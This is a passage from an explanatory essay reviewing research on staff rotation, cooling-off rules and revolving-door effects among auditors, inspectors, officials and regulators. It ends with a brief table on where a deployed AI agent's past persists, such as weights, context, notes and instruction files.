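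The company may keep the same accounting firm indefinitely. Lennox recounts in *Auditor tenure and rotation* that the act also ordered a study of mandatory firm rotation. GAO did the study and concluded in 2003 that such a rule "may not be the most efficient way" to improve audits, given its costs and the loss of the old firm's knowledge.

The European Union's 2014 audit regulation went further. It normally requires listed companies, banks and insurers to change their accounting firm after ten years. Member states may extend this to 20 years if the company invites competing bids, or to 24 if it hires two firms jointly. Lead partners must leave a client's audit after seven years and may return after three years away.

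### Seventeen thousand audits

The largest study of partner rotation, *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2017), uses confidential records of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US audit regulator. It covers 17,903 yearly audits of 3,333 clients of six large accounting firms from 2008 to 2014. The lead partner changed 3,852 times. According to CPA Practice Advisor (2020), 2,385 of these changes happened because the partner had reached the tenure limit.

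Nobody can observe audit quality directly, so Gipper and colleagues used about ten substitute measures. Some came from the accounts, such as large accruals, which are entries for income and costs that have not yet turned into cash. Managers can use accruals to make profits look better, and a good auditor should object. Others were failures discovered later, such as accounts the company had to correct or faults PCAOB inspectors found in the audit. They tested whether these measures changed between a partner's first and fifth year with a client, comparing each client with itself where they could.

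Almost none did. The data were precise enough to reveal a yearly change in accruals of 0.07% of a company's assets, so any sizeable effect on that measure would probably have shown up. Gipper and colleagues reached the same conclusion in the published version, where they found "little support" for benefits from a fresh look.

The one exception was that companies announced corrections to old accounts more often in the first two years after a change of partner. Yet accounts from a partner's later years were no more likely to need correction than accounts from the early ones. This suggests that new partners noticed errors their predecessors had missed, and that the predecessors had not become more careless over time. But this is only one measure out of many, and some exceptions will turn up by chance.

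Accounting firms also inspect their own audits, and these inspections found major failings 8.8% of the time. The rate rose by about 0.8 percentage points with each year of a partner's tenure, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out chance.

New audit partners may have avoided doing worse work because their firms spent extra time replacing the knowledge that rotation removed. Gipper and colleagues found that audits took more hours in a new partner's first year, and that the hours then fell. At large clients, the incoming partner also seems to have shadowed the outgoing one for a while before taking over.

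These results also don't show that the five-year limit is pointless. No partner in the data was supposed to stay longer than five years, so comparing the first year with the fifth can't show what would happen in the twelfth. Gipper and colleagues suggest that the limit may be short enough to prevent a serious decline.

### Why other studies disagree

Gipper and colleagues list four earlier studies of mandatory partner rotation. Two found that audits improved, one found that they got worse, and one found no change.

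In one of the favourable studies, Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang (2014) counted audit adjustments in China. These are corrections that the auditor makes to a company's draft accounts before publication, and they are closer to an inspector's list of violations than accruals are. New partners made adjustments more often in their first year, as a fresh look would predict. But departing partners also made more of them in their last year, when they knew the client best, perhaps because they wanted to leave nothing embarrassing for a successor to find. If so, a fixed leaving date improves work before anyone has moved, and an early surprise transfer would lose that benefit. A rise in adjustments could also mean that managers submitted worse drafts, although it is not clear why they would do so just before and just after a change of partner.

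Part of the disagreement probably comes from weak data. One American study covered only 90 audits. Others lacked the partners' names and assumed that each partner left after exactly five years, although Gipper and colleagues found that more than a third of changes came early. Partners who left early without an obvious reason, such as retirement or promotion, more often left behind accounts that needed correction. Accounting firms apparently remove some partners after poor audits. If a study mixed these cases with scheduled rotation, improvements from replacing weak partners could look like effects of rotation.

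Changing the whole accounting firm loses more knowledge of the client than changing only the partner, because the staff and their files go too. Gipper and colleagues studied 431 such changes. In the first year, the new firm was more likely to report serious weaknesses in the client's financial controls, which could be a benefit of fresh eyes. But PCAOB inspectors were also more likely to find fault with the new firm's audit. Gipper and colleagues think unfamiliarity with the client explains both results. However, these companies did not have to change firms, and a company that chooses to may already be in trouble.

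Italy has made listed companies change accounting firms since the 1970s, which avoids that problem. Mara Cameran and colleagues (2015) found that the quality of reported earnings there was lower in the first three years after a compulsory change than in later years. Under Italy's nine-year limit, that would be a third of each firm's time with a client. Because the rule applied to every listed company, they could not compare Italian companies with and without rotation. Their result therefore shows that new firms take time to learn, but it does not show that a firm in its twentieth year would do better than one in its fifth.

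### Who pays and who looks

A new auditor whom the factory has chosen and pays still has a reason to please it. In the factory study, auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the supplier paid, twice the difference for a returning auditor, though both estimates are uncertain enough that the true effects could be about the same size. Brands nearly always decided who would pay, and Short and colleagues learned in interviews that brands did not base that decision on the factory's record.

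In an experiment in Gujarat, India, Duflo and colleagues changed several parts of the audit system at once. Factories there normally hired and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. These auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59%. The researchers divided 473 plants at random into two groups. One kept the old system, and the other got auditors who were randomly assigned, paid centrally and rechecked. In the second year the researchers also rewarded these auditors for accuracy. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants reduced their pollution.

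That is a far bigger change than any of the studies of new inspectors found, and it comes from a randomised experiment. But the gap between 80% and 4% is weak evidence about pay and rotation in general. Auditors in Gujarat were writing down false numbers, which is easier to stop than overlooking a blocked exit, and they had a lot of room to improve. The rechecking may also have contributed more to the improvement than the central pay did.

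Where the inspected party pays the inspector, it seems sensible to change that before worrying about how long inspectors stay. That reform wouldn't help a government agency, because the public already pays its inspectors. Repeating some of an inspector's checks would still work there, and the agency can do it without moving her.

### A different person or a less familiar one?

A newcomer can find more than her predecessor just because they are different people, so finding more doesn't by itself show that the predecessor had become too friendly.

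Suppose a factory has ten faults. Anna finds seven, and the factory repairs them. If she returns and overlooks the same three again, she reports nothing. Ben is no better an auditor than Anna, but he tends to overlook different things, so he might find two of the three. He would then report more than Anna, even though she hasn't grown fond of anyone at the factory.

Most of the inspection results fit this story as well as they fit a loss of objectivity. If Anna keeps missing the same faults while new ones of the same kind appear, the missed faults will accumulate. The longer she has been visiting, the more the next inspector will find, as Jin and Lee observed in Florida. Recalls will also become more frequent, as they did at the device plants. The corrections to old company accounts fit Anna's case even better, because errors were no more common late in a partner's tenure than early on.

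An agency could separate the two explanations by sending a returning inspector and a new one to the same site in the same week, without letting them compare notes. If each finds faults that the other missed, the gain comes from having a second person. If the returning inspector noticed the same faults but left them out of her report, she has probably become too lenient. Return visits would also help when another investigator has visited in between. He should have caught what the first one habitually misses, but her friendships at the plant may have survived. Ball and colleagues had 423 such visits, 27% of the total.

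New inspectors seem to lose their advantage quickly. The differences in Florida and at the device plants appeared by the second visit. The extra corrections to company accounts continued for two years, but a partner may need that long to go through a large client's books. A five-year limit on postings would give an agency only one first visit every five years.

An agency can get more first visits by occasionally sending an inspector who is new to the site along with the regular one. The NRC already does this on a small scale when a resident inspector spends a week at another plant. If the regular inspector merely overlooks certain faults, a list of what the newcomer found may be enough to correct this. But if she has started to make excuses for the plant, she may dismiss the newcomer's findings, and her supervisor will have to decide which inspector to believe.

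## What does rotation cost?

Sending a newcomer along with the regular inspector takes a few days of someone's time. Replacing her is a bigger loss, because much of what she knows and the trust she has built leave with her. New audit partners need extra hours in their first year, and American embassies go a median of about 100 days without an ambassador before the next one arrives.

Turnover was much faster in Afghanistan, where the United States spent 20 years trying to rebuild the state. Most of its military and civilian staff left after a year or less, which Sopko (2020), the special inspector general for Afghanistan reconstruction (SIGAR), called an "annual lobotomy". About 80% of the embassy's staff left each summer, according to the Washington Examiner's *War auditor compares Afghan policy to ‘lobotomy’* (2020). Sopko, in office since 2012, was by then working with his fifth ambassador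 and sixth commanding general. A speech published by SIGAR (2018) quotes John Paul Vann, an American army adviser, on the same problem in Vietnam: "We have one year's experience twelve times over."

### Lost knowledge and tired counterparts

In 2013 newly arrived staff at the command that built up the Afghan forces requested $195.2 million for military trucks. They didn't know that their predecessors had made an identical request, which the White House had approved. According to SIGAR's *Staffing the Mission* (2024), they were under pressure to spend quickly and bought the trucks again, although the Afghan government did not need them.

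A good file could have prevented that mistake, but other knowledge is harder to write down. One official at USAID, the American aid agency, needed half a tour just to learn which projects were under way and where. Advisers to the Afghan forces spent several months winning their counterparts' trust, which often left them only six to nine months to give useful advice.

Turnover is also tiring for the counterparts. From 2003 to 2009, eight different National Guard units took charge of training the Afghan army, and the Afghans had to adjust to each one's expectations. One aid contractor had three American supervisors in succession, each with different ideas about reporting. Some of its monthly reports were three pages long, and others ran to more than 1,000.

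Ronald Neumann, a former US ambassador to Afghanistan, told SIGAR that because the Americans kept changing their priorities, Afghans "did not want to get involved in any one particular system". That was reasonable. A counterpart who dislikes an official's demands can agree politely and do little, since the next official may want something else. Managers at a nuclear plant could do the same with an inspector they expect to leave in six months.

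It is less clear that longer tours would have helped. Marc Grossman, a former US special representative for Afghanistan and Pakistan, pointed out that most American officials rarely left the embassy compound, so a second year there would have taught them little about Afghans. NATO had a few civilian advisers who had been in Kabul for seven years or more, but the security analyst Jonathan Schroden recalled that nobody listened to them. They knew why earlier plans had failed, but newcomers took their warnings for pessimism.

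Afghanistan is a poor guide to the cost of a five-year posting in a peaceful country. The staff worked in a war, many lacked the right training, and politicians kept changing the deadlines. SIGAR doubts that better staffing could have made up for a weak strategy.

### Work that outlasts the posting

Officials who will soon leave have less reason to start work with long-term benefits or to worry about long-term risks. In Afghanistan, contracting officers could approve projects knowing that they would be gone before the work was finished. One senior American official said that each new unit would call its task difficult, report progress halfway through its tour and declare its goals met by the end, after which the next unit would again call the task difficult.

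The repeated-game arithmetic for bribery also applies to honest work. Suppose an inspector could compile a record of every past fault at her plant, which would take 5 units of effort now and save the office 1 unit in every later year. If each year of delay reduces a saving's value by 10%, all the future savings together are worth 0.9/0.1 = 9 units today. That is more than the 5 units of effort, so the record is worth compiling.

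Now suppose that she counts only the savings she will be there to enjoy, and that her agency moves her with a probability of 1/5 at the end of each year. Each further year then counts for 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 of the one before, and to her the savings are worth only

0.72/(1 − 0.72) ≈ 2.6

This is less than the 5 units of effort, so she doesn't compile the record. Yet the same rate of rotation was too slow to break up the yearly exchange of favours in the earlier bribery example. With these numbers, rotation discourages useful work without stopping the corruption. Other numbers would give other results, and many officials care what happens after they leave. Still, when an agency uses rotation to shorten an official's horizon for bribes, it also shortens her horizon for everything else.

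### When a project leader leaves

Most international aid organisations accept these costs, at least on paper. Heinzel and Tobin found in *Managing Turnover* that 45 of the 54 main international organisations in development refer to rotation or staff mobility in their public documents. Under the World Bank's "3-5-7 rule", staff should stay in an assignment for at least three years and look for another by the fifth. After seven years, their managers help to move them.

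A World Bank project has a task team leader, who deals with the borrowing government, oversees purchasing and reports on progress. Heinzel and Tobin cite two studies, by Denizer and colleagues (2013) and Bulman and colleagues (2017), which found that projects at the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank tended to do worse when their leaders changed. This doesn't prove that the changes caused the worse results. A leader may try to leave a failing project, or a manager may replace the leader because it is failing.

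Heinzel and Tobin (2025) link unexpected departures of project leaders to worse procurement and to more complaints to the Inspection Panel, which hears from people who believe a Bank project has harmed them. They argue that a leader who leaves suddenly takes away knowledge of unfinished negotiations and likely breaches, and that borrowers can exploit the gap in supervision. Trouble in a project could also cause a leader to leave suddenly, so the departures may not have caused these problems. But if much of the harm occurs because departures are unexpected, then studies that group all changes of leader together overstate the harm from scheduled rotation.

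Heinzel and Tobin have planned a survey experiment to find out which changes of leader do the most damage. Respondents, ideally World Bank staff, will each read about four projects and judge how likely each project is to succeed. The survey will randomly vary six project features, such as whether the old leader left on schedule, whether there was a proper handover and whether the new leader knows the region. They need at least 150 respondents to detect a difference of a quarter of a point on a four-point scale.

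The researchers do not appear to have published any results yet, and the graphs in their plan use simulated data. The survey will measure what staff believe about turnover rather than project outcomes. Every project in it has changed leader, so it can compare good and bad changes but can't show what the Bank would gain by leaving a leader in place.

### What are local roots worth?

If local knowledge is valuable, officials who come from an area should do better there than outsiders. Two studies tested this in the Indian Administrative Service, India's elite civil service, and their results seem to conflict. The service assigns each officer to one state, normally for life, and reserves about two-thirds of the places in each state for outsiders.

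In *Local Embeddedness and Bureaucratic Performance*, Bhavnani and Lee (2017) tested whether districts with more officers from the same state gained more high schools between 1991 and 2001. Senior officers can lobby for the districts they want, so they used the placement of new recruits, whom states often assign by arbitrary methods such as alphabetical order. Raising the share of local officers by 27 percentage points led to about eight more villages with high schools per decade in a typical district, an increase of 4.6%.

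Xu, Bertrand and Burgess (2021), in *Organization of the State*, asked 831 senior officials, politicians, business leaders, journalists and others to rate officers they knew or knew of. The study relied on a quirk of the assignment rules, under which recruits compete for places in their home state only with others from that state in the same caste category. A recruit with no such competitor that year is much more likely to be posted there. Officers serving in their home state scored 0.28 points lower for effectiveness on a five-point scale, about half the gap between officers who had been suspended and those who had not. They also scored lower for honesty and for resisting improper political pressure.

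| | Bhavnani and Lee | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Villages with a high school | Ratings by people who deal with officers |
| Officers | Those in district posts, mostly early in their careers | Those with at least eight years' service, up to the most senior |
| Average effect of local origin | Positive | Negative |
| Where the effect appears | Districts with higher literacy and newspaper circulation | States with more corruption |

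The last row suggests one way to reconcile them. A local officer knows whom to ask and may care more about the place, but also has relatives and friends there who want favours. Granting favours is riskier where newspapers report on officials and people can read. Xu and colleagues found that home officers did at least as well as outsiders in the less corrupt states. Bhavnani and Lee found neither benefit nor harm from local officers in districts with low literacy.

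The choice of outcome could also explain the difference. Anyone can see whether a village has a school, and Bhavnani and Lee warn that local roots may help less with things that are harder to see, such as the quality of teaching. If an officer got a school built but gave the contract to a cousin, the school would count in the officer's favour in the first study, but the contract could lower the officer's ratings in the second. Seniority may also matter, since the gap in ratings was widest among the longest-serving officers in corrupt states. Because the studies differ in all these ways at once, they can't show which difference is decisive.

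Neither study measures the effect of time at a post, because home officers have local ties before they start. But outsiders spend decades in their assigned state. If they gradually went native there, one might expect their ratings to fall toward those of home officers, and in the more corrupt states this did not happen. This is only weak evidence against going native, because senior posts offer more opportunities for corruption, which could widen the gap even if outsiders were changing. The median posting also lasts 14 months, so outsiders may never settle in one place for long.

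### Postings for sale

Many of those moves within a state serve political or private ends. According to Bhavnani and Lee, Indian politicians use transfers to reward and punish officers, and some officials, particularly in the lower ranks, buy their postings with bribes. The Carnegie Endowment (2016) urged India's central and state governments to pass pending legislation against politically motivated transfers. Most states had stalled this legislation. The effect of transfers on public services is uncertain. Bhavnani and Lee cite a 2012 study by Iyer and Mani that found no effect on the provision of public goods, despite many complaints from officials and journalists.

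Customs services have the same problem, because some border posts offer far more opportunities for bribes than others. U4's *The efficacy of geographic staff rotation in preventing corruption*, a review of research on customs, describes officials in Benin who paid bribes to get lucrative posts. Once there, they took more bribes, partly to recover what they had paid. In Mexico, a customs official sold the secret rotation schedule to criminal groups, who then knew where each officer would be working.

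Corrupt managers can also use transfers to punish subordinates who refuse to take part in corruption. The evidence for this in U4's review is thinner, consisting of a theoretical argument and reports of unfair treatment. In a study of the Turkish police, most respondents thought their superiors often applied the rotation policy unfairly. One admitted getting a fake health report to avoid a transfer he regarded as a politically motivated demotion. Romania abolished compulsory rotation for sensitive posts in 2016, reportedly partly because people associated it with punishment under communism.

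A rule that moves everyone after the same time gives managers less power to sell postings or threaten officers with transfers than case-by-case decisions do. But if managers still choose where people go, they can use a scheduled move to send an honest officer to a remote border post. The World Customs Organization advises that rotation should be transparent, free of favouritism and a clearly understood condition of service. An agency can publish its rules without publishing the names, and could assign the most lucrative posts by lot. It would have to keep the results from smugglers, so officers would have less time to prepare.

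Rotation may still be worth the cost for some customs services. Moldova's customs administration reported that after it rotated 80% of the staff at its Cahul office in 2002, the office collected more revenue in one week than in the previous month. The administration was judging its own policy over a very short period, but a gain that large would pay for many staff moves. Namibia's police, by contrast, thought rotation reduced corruption but seldom used it because of the expense.

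### Making a change of staff cheaper

A predictable rotation date gives an agency time to find a successor and arrange practical matters such as access, and it lets the departing official finish or explain her work. In El Salvador, customs moved staff without making sure that all of them had the access they needed, which caused widespread delays. Staggering the dates should also help, because an office that replaces a few people at a time always has someone who remembers the previous year. If 80% of an embassy leaves in one summer, newcomers have few people to ask.

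A handover needs both documents and personal contact. SIGAR recommends that American agencies consider requiring departing staff to write an exit memo on contacts, continuing problems and what has and hasn't worked. The memos would go into a searchable database, and successors would have to read them. USAID already had a process for such memos but did not make them compulsory. A memo might well have prevented the second truck order. It would do less for trust, which is why the good handover in Heinzel and Tobin's planned survey includes both documents and a field visit. During an overlap, the departing official can introduce her successor to the counterparts.

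Even a thorough handover fails if the successor ignores it. Some incoming units in Afghanistan preferred their own methods and gave Afghans advice that contradicted the previous unit's. The opposite risk, as with the NRC's overlapping inspectors, is that the successor adopts the predecessor's bias along with the facts. The successor should check any note that vouches for the counterparts.

A successor with related experience has less to learn. Heinzel and Liese (2021), cited by Heinzel and Tobin, found that World Bank project leaders who had worked in the same region or sector were better at rebuilding trust and avoiding disruption. Experience in the region may bring a regional outlook, which was the worry behind Kissinger's transfers, but that risk is lower when the experience is in the same kind of work. For example, an inspector from a similar nuclear plant already understands the equipment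 and has no ties to the engineers at the new one.

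## What do cooling-off rules achieve?

A cooling-off rule lets an official stay in her post, so the agency keeps what she knows. It restricts her only after she leaves, usually for a year or two, but its main purpose is to weaken the career incentive while she is still in the job. An AI agent has no obvious equivalent of that incentive, because it will never look for a better-paid job.

The arithmetic used for bribes gives a rough idea of how much a wait matters. Say a bank examiner hopes for a job at the bank she supervises. It would pay W more per year than she earns now, and she again values money a year away at d times its face value. If she could start today and stay indefinitely, the extra pay would be worth W/(1 − d) to her. If she has to wait n years, and earns her present salary in the meantime, it is worth

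dⁿ × W/(1 − d)

With d = 0.9, a one-year wait reduces the job's value by 10% and a five-year wait by 41%. For an examiner ten years from retirement, a one-year wait reduces it by about 15%. So a one-year rule leaves most of the temptation in place, unless the bank won't hold the job open or wants her for contacts and inside knowledge that will soon be out of date.

### What the rules forbid

Most American federal cooling-off rules restrict whom a former official may represent before the government, rather than which jobs she may take. The narrow exceptions are rules that bar bank examiners and officials who award contracts from taking certain jobs (Maskell 2012, *Post-Employment, “Revolving Door,” Laws for Federal Personnel*). The table sets out the main rules for bank examiners and auditors.

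| Who | What the rule forbids | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Senior bank examiner, if she held that role at a bank for at least 2 of her last 12 months | Taking a job with that bank or its holding company | 1 year |
| Senior federal employee, defined by salary | Contacting her former agency for someone else to influence any official matter | 1 year |
| Any former FDIC employee | Contacting the FDIC for someone else to influence a specific case she worked on | For life |
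| Accounting firm whose former auditor is now the client's chief executive, finance chief or similar | Auditing the client, if that person worked on its audit in the year before the new audit began | 1 year |
| Lead or reviewing audit partner who has served five years | Returning to the client's audit | 5 years |

The ban on joining a bank covers few people, because an examiner counts as senior only if she has continuing, lead responsibility for one institution. FDIC officials told GAO that this generally means the examiners-in-charge of large banks, since examiners visit smaller banks only every 12 to 18 months. Between January 2017 and June 2019, the rule applied to four departing FDIC employees.

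The limit on contacting a former agency covers more people but forbids less. A senior lawyer who leaves the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, can start the next day at a firm that defends clients against it. For a year she can't write to or meet with SEC staff on a client's behalf, but she can tell her new colleagues what to say to them.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act's one-year rule for auditors restricts the accounting firm. A company may hire its auditor as finance chief at any time, but it may then have to find another firm to do the audit. The five-year absence for audit partners instead guards against familiarity with the client.

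Some cooling-off rules apply to people arriving from industry. When the FDIC hires someone from a bank it supervises, it bars them for a year from working on matters involving that bank. *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* (McCombs School of Business) describes research by Kubic, Silva and Toynbee (2026) on SEC reviews of company filings, and concludes that rules of one or two years may underestimate how long professional loyalties last.

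### Two rival predictions

One would expect an official who wants a job with a firm to go easy on it. Economists call this the rent-seeking or capture hypothesis. In *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, De Chiara and Schwarz (2023) point out that officials and firms can learn what to expect from past behaviour and industry custom without making a deal, so investigators may have no agreement to find.

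The human capital or schooling hypothesis predicts the opposite, that the hope of a private job makes a regulator tougher. A law firm that defends companies against the SEC needs people who know how the SEC builds a case, and a young SEC lawyer can show that she knows this by winning difficult cases. If this is right, a cooling-off rule removes a reason to work hard.

### Patent examiners and the firms that hired them

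Examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office decide whether an inventor gets a patent and how much it covers. Many leave within a few years for the law firms that file applications for inventors, where the pay is much higher. Supervisors must approve junior examiners' decisions, but *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) describes this approval as mostly a "rubber stamp".

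Tabakovic and Wollmann linked more than a million applications to the examiners who decided them and the firms that later hired those examiners. This let them compare how the same examiner treated different firms. The office assigns applications within each specialist group more or less at random, so an examiner could not pick out a favoured firm's easy applications.

Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firm that later hired them. Later patents cited those granted to a future employer 21% to 27% less often, which suggests the extra patents were weaker.

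This could still have an innocent explanation. An examiner might favour a firm because she admires its work, and later join it for the same reason. Or the firm might hire her because she happened to approve its applications. Tabakovic and Wollmann therefore looked at firms that might have hired her but didn't. She presumably also hoped to find work at other firms in her eventual employer's ZIP code, and grant rates for those firms were 6.2% to 11% higher. The favouritism was also stronger in years when firms were hiring.

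A further test looked at where examiners had gone to university. Examiners who left for law firms often went to work near where they had studied, and while still at the patent office they had granted more patents to firms in that area. Examiners who stayed at the office showed no such pattern. A firm's gratitude for past approvals can't explain this result, because examiners choose their universities long before they see any applications. These tests make the capture explanation fairly convincing for patent examiners.

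### SEC lawyers and credit-rating analysts

The evidence from the SEC mostly supports the opposite prediction. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) followed 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers later left for private law firms. The study measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether the Justice Department also brought criminal proceedings, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive.

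Lawyers who left for private firms had won larger damages than their colleagues in cases that included damages, but their cases were no more likely to involve criminal proceedings or charges against the chief executive. The difference was clearer for those who joined firms specialising in SEC defence. Compared with lawyers who joined a firm in the middle of the range for specialisation, those who joined one at the 75th percentile had won 28% higher damages, and their cases were 6.8% more likely to involve criminal proceedings and 7.4% more likely to involve charges against the chief executive. On some measures, however, lawyers bound for specialist firms were softer if they worked in Washington or joined a firm with many former SEC staff, perhaps because those employers value contacts more than skill in court.

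Credit-rating analysts are in a similar position to officials, because they judge how risky a bank's securities are and the bank may later hire them. In *The Job Rating Game*, Kempf (2019) studied 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's and 24,406 of their ratings from 2000 to 2009. A separate team at Moody's later corrected ratings that proved wrong, which gave Kempf a measure of accuracy that the original analyst did not control.

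Analysts whose accuracy was one standard deviation above average were 78% more likely to be hired by a prestigious investment bank. To test whether the prospect of a job made them work harder, Kempf used changes in banks' demand for staff and the departures of colleagues who had started in the same year but rated other products. A one-standard-deviation rise in an analyst's chance of being hired improved accuracy by 38% to 44%.

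Kempf also found signs of favouritism. Optimistic ratings in general did not help an analyst get hired, but optimism about one bank's deals raised the chance of a job at that bank. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, likewise found that analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before moving, but not the ratings of other firms they covered. According to Tabakovic and Wollmann, the inflation was modest, at roughly a tenth of a standard deviation.

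So both predictions can be true of the same person. An analyst can rate most deals carefully to build a reputation and still be generous to the bank she hopes to join. The studies also differ in that deHaan and colleagues compared lawyers with other lawyers, which is a good way to detect general effort, while Tabakovic and Wollmann compared how the same examiner treated different firms, which is better for detecting favours.

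Kempf concludes that banning analysts from joining firms they have recently rated would reduce their effort less than a broad ban would. The rule for senior bank examiners is similarly narrow, and it restricts an examiner little because she has supervised one large bank and can still work for its competitors. The same rule would restrict a patent examiner much more, because she may have handled applications from most of the law firms that would want to hire her.

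### What happened when governments introduced the rules

Few researchers have studied the rules themselves. American states adopted cooling-off rules at different times, so *What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?* (Law and Long, 2012) could compare electricity prices in states with and without them from 1960 to 1996. State commissioners regulate these prices, so if the hope of a job with a power company had made them generous to the industry, prices should have fallen once a law reduced that hope.

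Household and commercial prices didn't fall. Industrial prices were 5% to 9% lower in the first four years after a law, but the effect was gone by the fifth. Even the temporary fall is doubtful, because Law and Long's estimates already put industrial prices about 4% below their baseline in the year before a law, although that gap could be chance. Compared with that year, the largest fall is only about 5%. Law and Long suggest the effect faded because regulators eventually had to let companies recover their rising costs, or because the companies found other ways to influence regulators.

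The laws may also have affected who served as a commissioner and for how long. Among 97 commissioners who left between 1994 and 2005, those whose state barred them from working on their old cases had served about three years less and were 40 percentage points less likely to go into the private sector. An earlier study, *Revolving door laws and state public utility commissioners* (Law and Long, 2011), found that commissioners in states with such laws had less expertise. These samples are small, and states with and without the laws may differ in other ways.

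### Staying just below the threshold

The one-year limit on contacting a former agency applies only to federal employees whose base salary reaches a threshold ($172,400 in 2021). In *Closing the Revolving Door*, Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023) used payroll records to test whether staff avoided crossing it. In 33 of the 166 agencies they studied, including the SEC and the FDIC, unusually many employees earned just under the threshold. The paper estimates that about half the staff in those agencies keep their pay below the threshold because of the rule, and that some would give up about $6,400 a year to do so.

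These employees had earned more promotions and bonuses than their peers, but as they approached the threshold their promotions became rarer and their pay rose more slowly. Those who stayed just below it were also more likely to leave the government and become lobbyists. An agency can therefore lose some of its best candidates for senior posts because of a rule that doesn't apply to them after they leave. Congressional staff have a similar one-year rule with its own salary threshold, and Wirsching's *Sorting for K Street* found that they also keep their pay below it.

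The SEC provides a useful check, because nearly all its staff were exempt until April 2014. Salaries there clustered below the threshold only after the exemption ended. Kalmenovitz and colleagues compared 609 enforcement lawyers who earned within $5,000 of the threshold between 2010 and 2017. After the change, lawyers just above the threshold, who now faced the limit, increased their enforcement activity relative to those just below. They also became more willing to bring cases that defendants would fight.

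This suggests that the hope of a private job had been making them lenient. But people could partly choose which side of the threshold to be on. After the change, the share just below it rose from 64% to 94%. The few who remained above it may never have planned to leave, and may have enforced the rules more strictly anyway.

The result also seems to contradict deHaan and colleagues, who found that SEC lawyers with private careers ahead of them were tougher, but the two studies measure different things. deHaan and colleagues could see only what happened after the SEC had filed a civil case, and they warn that leniency might come earlier, in decisions not to file one. Kalmenovitz and colleagues counted the cases that lawyers brought. A lawyer looking for a private job might avoid some cases and fight hard in the ones she takes, because a win impresses employers and nobody outside the SEC knows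 about the cases she avoided.

Kalmenovitz and colleagues also used a model based on their estimates to predict the effects of other rules. Extending the ban from one year to two would reduce leniency by 0.5% and the supply of recruits by 0.13%. Abolishing it would increase leniency by 1.7% and recruitment by 0.2%. These effects are small partly because staff can avoid the ban by staying under the threshold. The figures depend on the model, but they give little reason to expect much from a longer ban with the same threshold.

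### The cost to recruitment

People may be less willing to take a government job if it limits what they can do next. The best evidence comes from elected politicians. By December 2025, forty American states had laws restricting what former officials could do. *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection* (Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues, 2026) compared state legislative elections from 1968 to 2022, before and after such laws.

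The laws reduced the share of former legislators who registered as lobbyists within a year of leaving office by 3.9 percentage points, from 6.1%. But fewer people ran for office. The average number of new candidates in a race fell by 0.14 from 0.92, and the share of candidates who stood unopposed rose by 9.4 percentage points from 31%. Independents and moderates were the most likely to decide against running, perhaps because people with strong political convictions care less about what they will earn later.

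Sitting legislators became more likely to run again under cooling-off rules. A rule that makes leaving less attractive can keep people in the same job for longer, which is a drawback for a government that also worries about familiarity. But Law and Long found that utility commissioners served shorter terms under such rules, so the effect probably depends on the job and the rule.

The effect on recruitment may also vary. Fisman and colleagues found no clear effect on candidates' education, while research they cite on Italian local politicians found that restrictions raised education levels. In Italy the usual next job was in a state-owned company or the bureaucracy, which may have drawn people with few other prospects into politics. The American pattern seems more relevant to an agency that hires specialists. deHaan and colleagues note that if the SEC closed off private careers, it would probably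 have to pay more or accept weaker lawyers.

### Checking the work after an examiner leaves

An agency can also let an examiner take the job and then check whether she was lenient. Since 2004, the FDIC's policy has been to review the workpapers (the notes and calculations behind an examination report) of any examiner-in-charge who joins a bank she examined in the previous 18 months. The reviewer checks whether the workpapers support her conclusions and whether her demands on the bank were reasonable.

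Unlike a ban, this approach doesn't limit anyone's career, and it covers the examiners of small banks, whom the one-year ban generally leaves out. An examiner who expects the review also has a reason to be careful beforehand.

The FDIC, however, often had no way of knowing when a review was due. GAO's *FDIC Could Better Address Regulatory Capture Risks* (2020) explains that in 1993 the agency stopped requiring departing staff to report their new employer, and that it did not restore the requirement when it introduced the reviews. It relied on examiners to withdraw from an examination if they began job talks with the bank. If an examiner waited until the examination was over to begin talks, no withdrawal was needed, and the FDIC might never find out. GAO recommended that the FDIC collect the information when people leave, as the OCC already did with a questionnaire.

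The FDIC also generally deleted the workpapers for banks in satisfactory condition after one examination cycle, keeping only the final report. A reviewer could therefore seldom tell whether an examiner had been lenient with the same bank for years. GAO suggested keeping the workpapers longer and restricting who could read them.

The review can miss favouritism even when the file is complete. It covers only the bank that hired the examiner, but the patent study suggests that officials also favour firms that might have hired them and didn't. If the examiner chose not to look closely at a risky group of loans, her papers may contain nothing wrong, and the FDIC would have to send someone else to look at the loans to find the problem.

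## What does a long-deployed AI agent carry from one task to the next?

The language model at the core of an AI agent normally keeps nothing from one session to the next. If an agent's output includes a detail from last week, software has usually put text containing that detail back into the model's input. This makes an agent's past easier to inspect than a bank examiner's. An examiner who has gone easy on a bank for years may leave little trace of it in her papers, because most of what she knows about the bank is in her head.

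| Where the past persists | Who writes it | Who can read it | How to erase it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The developer, through training | Nobody can read them as text | Retrain or replace the model |
| Context window | The principal, the counterparts, the agent and its tools | Anyone with access to the session's record | Start a new session |
| Automatic summary | Usually the model doing the task | Anyone with access to the session's record | Start a new session |
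| Saved notes | The agent | Anyone who can open the files | Delete the notes and any copies |
| Instruction files | Usually the principal's staff | Anyone who can open the files | Edit the files |
| Later training on logged sessions | The developer, using what everyone wrote | Nobody can read the result as text | Retrain without those logs |

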